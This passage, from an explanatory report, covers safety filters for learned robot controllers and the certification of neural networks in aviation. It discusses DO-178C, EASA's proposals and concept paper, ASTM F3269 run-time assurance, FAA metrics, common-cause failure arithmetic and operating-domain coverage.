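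They also prove that small errors do not accumulate. The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −γh. If the policy misses this requirement by at most ν, then dh/dt ≥ −γh − ν. The right-hand side reaches zero at h = −ν/γ, so h cannot fall below that value. If ν is 0.1 m/s and γ is 2 per second, a robot can go at most 5 cm past its safety margin. This bound holds when the policy sets the robot's velocity directly. When the policy sets the acceleration, the corresponding bound allows an overshoot that can use up most of the margin, so the researchers rely on tests.

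They tested policies of that second kind on small quadrotors, with no filter at any point. In 17 of 18 flights, with three or five drones, every drone reached its goal without contact. The smallest distance between two drones' centres in those 17 flights was 18 cm, and the propellers touch at 13 cm. This is good evidence that the method works outside a simulator, but with one unsuccessful flight in 18, the true failure rate could be as high as 24 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The drones also flew at a fixed height, and a motion capture system supplied their positions, so the tests did not include onboard sensor errors.

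### Keeping the filter in place

A policy's dependence on its safety filter matters less if the filter stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and used with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the constraints in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses this dependence to train robots to choose tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections from a filter that stays in place. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through the filter, without any safety term in its reward. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the wrapper and its penalty together worsened results on pendulum, cart-pole and quadrotor tasks, so the separate effect of each is unclear.

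A policy that depends on its filter gives the filter more chances to fail. Suppose a filter misses one in 1,000 of the unsafe actions it should correct, and each miss is independent. In two-dimensional docking with the stored safe region, Hamilton and colleagues' agents trained with penalties needed about 1.1 corrections per run, so the filter would miss one in about 900 runs. Agents trained without penalties needed 242 per run, so the filter would miss at least one in about a fifth of all runs. Engineers who replace a controller but keep the same filter should count the interventions again and also run the new controller in simulation without the filter.

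## Aviation regulation: what evidence a learned component needs

An airline cannot put a learned component into service until an aviation authority accepts the evidence that it is safe. The existing rules are designed for software that programmers write line by line, and much of the evidence they require does not exist for a trained network. European and US authorities are working on rules for machine learning but have not finished them.

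### Why full code coverage reveals little about a network

Airborne software normally has to meet DO-178C, an industry standard that grades software by the worst effect of its failure. A failure of level A software could be catastrophic, while a failure at level E would not affect safety. At the upper levels, developers go through four main steps:

1. They write down what the software must do, in more and more detail, until a programmer can turn each requirement into code.
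2. They trace every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement.
3. They test each requirement, including with invalid inputs and failed sensors.
4. They record which parts of the code the tests ran. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function nobody asked for.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* calls this level of documentation and verification the foundation of aviation software certification. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if the gap is below 42.8 m and the car is moving", three tests are enough. Both conditions hold in the first test, and a different one fails in each of the other two.

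The program that runs a neural network contains hardly any decisions. For every neuron, it repeats the same few lines, which multiply, add and replace negative sums with zero. A single input that switches one neuron on and another off therefore runs every line and takes both branches, which gives complete code coverage. Coverage would almost certainly still be complete if somebody replaced all 13,305 parameters of an ACAS Xu network with random numbers.

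Tracing also fails, because no requirement corresponds to an individual weight. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) therefore describes the requirement-driven framework as unsuitable for certifying systems that learn from data. The safety net for ACAS Xu avoids the problem by using the table as the requirement, but this works only where a complete table exists.

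The conventional process can still show that the program multiplies and adds correctly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites work that fitted some learned components, including a network that classifies runway signs, into this process up to level C. The paper concludes that developers need methods made specifically for AI at higher levels.

### The European proposals

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing AI rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets out general specifications in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, but comments did not close until March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. EASA planned a second proposal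 for 2026 to apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

EASA sorts AI systems by the role they leave to people. Level 0 systems collect and analyse information but are not linked to any decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems decide or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The November proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. A taxiing system that a pilot supervises would probably be Level 2, and a cargo drone that nobody supervises would probably be Level 3.

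According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone blog 120mAGL, EASA's proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. If this is right, the components that need the strongest evidence cannot yet be approved under it.

EASA explores some of these gaps in a concept paper, a document that sets out its thinking before it writes rules. The latest draft, Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026), appeared on 3 June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules and facts) and Level 3. A concept paper is not law, but EASA already applies the first two issues to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for features that the existing rules do not cover.

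### What EASA asks for

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions that an authority should put to a developer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes the more technical objectives of the concept paper. The table combines the two, with TaxiNet, the runway-tracking network, as an illustration:

| Subject | What the developer has to provide | Example for TaxiNet |
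|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | The limits of intended use, and evidence for the whole range within them | Runways, weather, times of day, and places where another runway crosses |
| Data | Control over how people collect, select and label data, and evidence that the data are representative | Pictures taken only at 9 am would not be enough |
| Generalisation | A numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs | Position errors on runways missing from the training data |
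| Robustness | Stable behaviour under disturbances and in rare conditions | Shadows, or dirt on the lens |
| Explainability | Information about the system's function, limits and outputs that suits the person using it | A warning to the crew that the position estimate is unreliable |
| Monitoring in service | A way to detect falling performance, changing data, misuse and incidents | A record of how often the camera and GPS disagree |

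EASA extends the usual V-shaped development process to include these tasks. In the V, developers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The new process is W-shaped because it adds a second descent and ascent, in which developers prepare the data, train the model and verify it.

The last row of the table concerns monitoring over months and years. EASA has also studied monitors that have to act within a second. *CoDANN II*, its joint report with Daedalean, a developer of camera systems for aircraft, examines runtime monitoring and the detection of unfamiliar inputs for a network that spots other aircraft.

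EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, alerts and a workable way to take over. The operator in Tempe had the authority to brake but was not watching the road.

A generalisation limit can come from statistics. Suppose a network is wrong on 1 per cent of 100,000 test pictures that played no part in training. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits how far the true error rate can exceed the measured one. With 95 per cent confidence, the excess is at most

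√(ln 20 / (2 × 100,000)) = 0.004,

so the true rate is no higher than 1.4 per cent. Halving the excess takes four times as many pictures. The pictures also have to be independent and come from the conditions of actual service, and successive frames from one camera are far from independent.

For networks with few inputs, a proof can replace the confidence level. Clavière, of the aerospace company Collins, repeatedly divides the input space and uses formal verification to bound the error, much as the box-by-box check did for ACAS Xu. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that such verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons and needs full access to the weights. A developer who buys a network from a supplier may not have that access.

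### ASTM F3269 and the joint industry standard

ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for run-time assurance, its term for bounding a complex function's behaviour from outside. Cofer's team followed it for the TaxiNet wrapper. The standard's design is a general form of Simplex, in which the complex function can be a neural network and the fallback is a recovery function, such as levelling the wings or braking. The design also includes an input manager, which supplies the monitor with trustworthy data.

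Under the standard, developers must verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function as strictly as the hazard requires. They can use conventional methods because these parts are simple. They need less evidence for the complex function, but they must still determine the recoverable set for their own aircraft. An authority must also accept the standard as a suitable method for the project.

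A second standard, AS6983, will cover how developers build the learned component. A joint working group of SAE, a US-based standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing it. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the group among EASA's partners. In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still described the standard as forthcoming. Until it appears, developers lack an agreed way to meet many of the objectives in the W-shaped process and have to negotiate more of the evidence case by case.

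### The position of the US authority

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is also developing guidance, and intends to adapt established safety principles rather than replace the current standards. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in service. The first kind is easier to fit into existing practice because the regulator examines the same network that flies. Military & Aerospace Electronics notes that even occasional retraining raises new certification questions.

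The FAA has also looked at how to measure the quality of a trained model. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that it treats the characteristics of the training data as necessary conditions for verification and proposes two indicators. One, S², indicates whether the training data adequately cover the operating range. The other is the familiar R², which measures how well a model fits:

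R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

An R² of 1 means a perfect fit. Suppose a network reproduces 999 of 1,000 braking commands exactly and gets the other wrong by 5 m/s², the full force of the brakes. If the commands have a standard deviation of 2 m/s², R² is still 1 − 25/4,000, or about 0.994, which looks excellent. A low R² is a good reason to reject a network, but R² alone is not enough to accept one.

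### One shared cause in a hundred failures

Tests alone would take about three billion hours to show that a system meets civil aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A wrapper seems to make the target reachable, because an accident would require both the network and the monitor to fail.

Suppose the network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 100,000. If the two have nothing to do with each other, the combined rate is

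10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

which just meets the target.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the network's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as fog in front of a shared camera. With λ for the network's failure rate, β for the share of failures with a common cause and m for the chance that the monitor misses any other failure, the combined rate is

λ × (β + (1 − β)m) = 10⁻⁴ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 10⁻⁶ per hour.

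That is one failure in a million hours, a thousand times the target. A monitor that missed a tenth as many of the other failures would lower the rate by less than 0.1 per cent. Meeting the target without reducing β would require the network itself to fail less than once in ten million hours. Even if only one network failure in 100,000 shared a cause with a monitor failure, the original rate would double.

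The monitor that Chakraborty and colleagues built for TaxiNet aimed to catch 99.5 per cent of the pictures on which TaxiNet fails. If it caught the same share of whole failures, the system in this example would fail once in two million hours. The fallback matters just as much, because if it failed in one takeover out of 1,000, the system would fail once in ten million hours even with a perfect monitor.

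Flight tests cannot confirm figures like these. To show that a monitor misses no more than one network failure in 100,000, engineers would have to observe about 300,000 network failures without a miss. At one failure in 10,000 hours, that would take about three billion hours, as long as testing without a wrapper. They can provoke failures in simulation instead, but only the kinds they think of. The rest of the argument has to come from the design, especially from giving the monitor its own sensors, software and power supply.

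Authorities do not normally accept a failure rate for software. DO-178C assigns none and relies instead on how thoroughly the developers worked. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for proving that one meets the target. It shows that, once a monitor works reasonably well, removing a shared sensor can increase safety far more than improving the monitor's software.

### Which inputs belong to the operating domain

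This evidence applies only within the operating domain, which developers must define themselves. EASA distinguishes the operational domain, in which the whole system works, from the operational design domain of the learned component inside it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that developers receive no further guidance on these concepts and proposes a framework for defining them.

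EASA's guidelines call for complete coverage of the design domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) states that no standard engineering method exists for demonstrating this coverage. Dividing each of ten parameters into ten ranges gives ten billion combinations. At a thousand tests a second, testing each combination once would take 116 days. With 15 parameters, it would take over 30,000 years.

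A formal proof can cover a continuous range of inputs, but engineers first have to specify the range's limits. They usually take the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and allow every combination. Liu, an engineer at Collins, criticises this as overly conservative in the talk *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, because sensor readings in an aircraft often depend on each other, so some of the allowed combinations cannot occur. A counterexample that uses one of these combinations has no meaning for certification.

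For example, suppose the training data cover altitudes from sea level, where air pressure is 1,013 hPa, to 12,000 m, where it is 194 hPa, and follow the standard atmosphere exactly. If the verifier lets altitude and pressure vary independently over their ranges, it also checks an aircraft at 12,000 m with sea-level pressure outside. If the network fails there, the verifier reports a counterexample that cannot occur in flight.

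Liu instead proposes the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every recorded point. Each point in the hull is a weighted average of recorded points, so linear equations and inequalities describe the hull, and current verifiers can use it directly. In the example, the hull fills only about 11 per cent of the rectangle that the independent ranges cover.

A hull can still include unrealistic conditions and omit real ones. At 6,000 m, the standard pressure is 472 hPa, but the hull includes pressures up to 604 hPa because it fills the space between the curved line of data points and the straight line connecting its ends. On a cold winter day, the real pressure at that height might be 450 hPa. This point lies outside the hull because the data contained no cold days, so the proof does not cover it. More varied data would close this gap, but nobody can tell from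 the recorded data alone which conditions are missing.

A failed sensor can give the network a combination of inputs that is impossible in real flight. An altimeter stuck at 12,000 m would give a landing aircraft the combination that the hull leaves out, and conventional approval requires tests with faulty inputs. Engineers therefore should not dismiss every counterexample outside the hull. They could widen the hull by a margin for conditions missing from the data, prove the main properties for it, and have a monitor switch to the fallback if the inputs leave the hull in flight. A hull that is too small would then cause unnecessary switches instead of leaving an unproven network in control, as long as the fallback does not rely on the faulty sensor.

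The difficulty also affects counterexamples at the edge of a range. Cofer (2023) reports a formal analysis of a Boeing network for collision avoidance. The analysis showed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away, but does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Before engineers retrain the network, they have to establish whether an aircraft under its control could get into that position, which requires a closed-loop analysis like Bak and Tran's.
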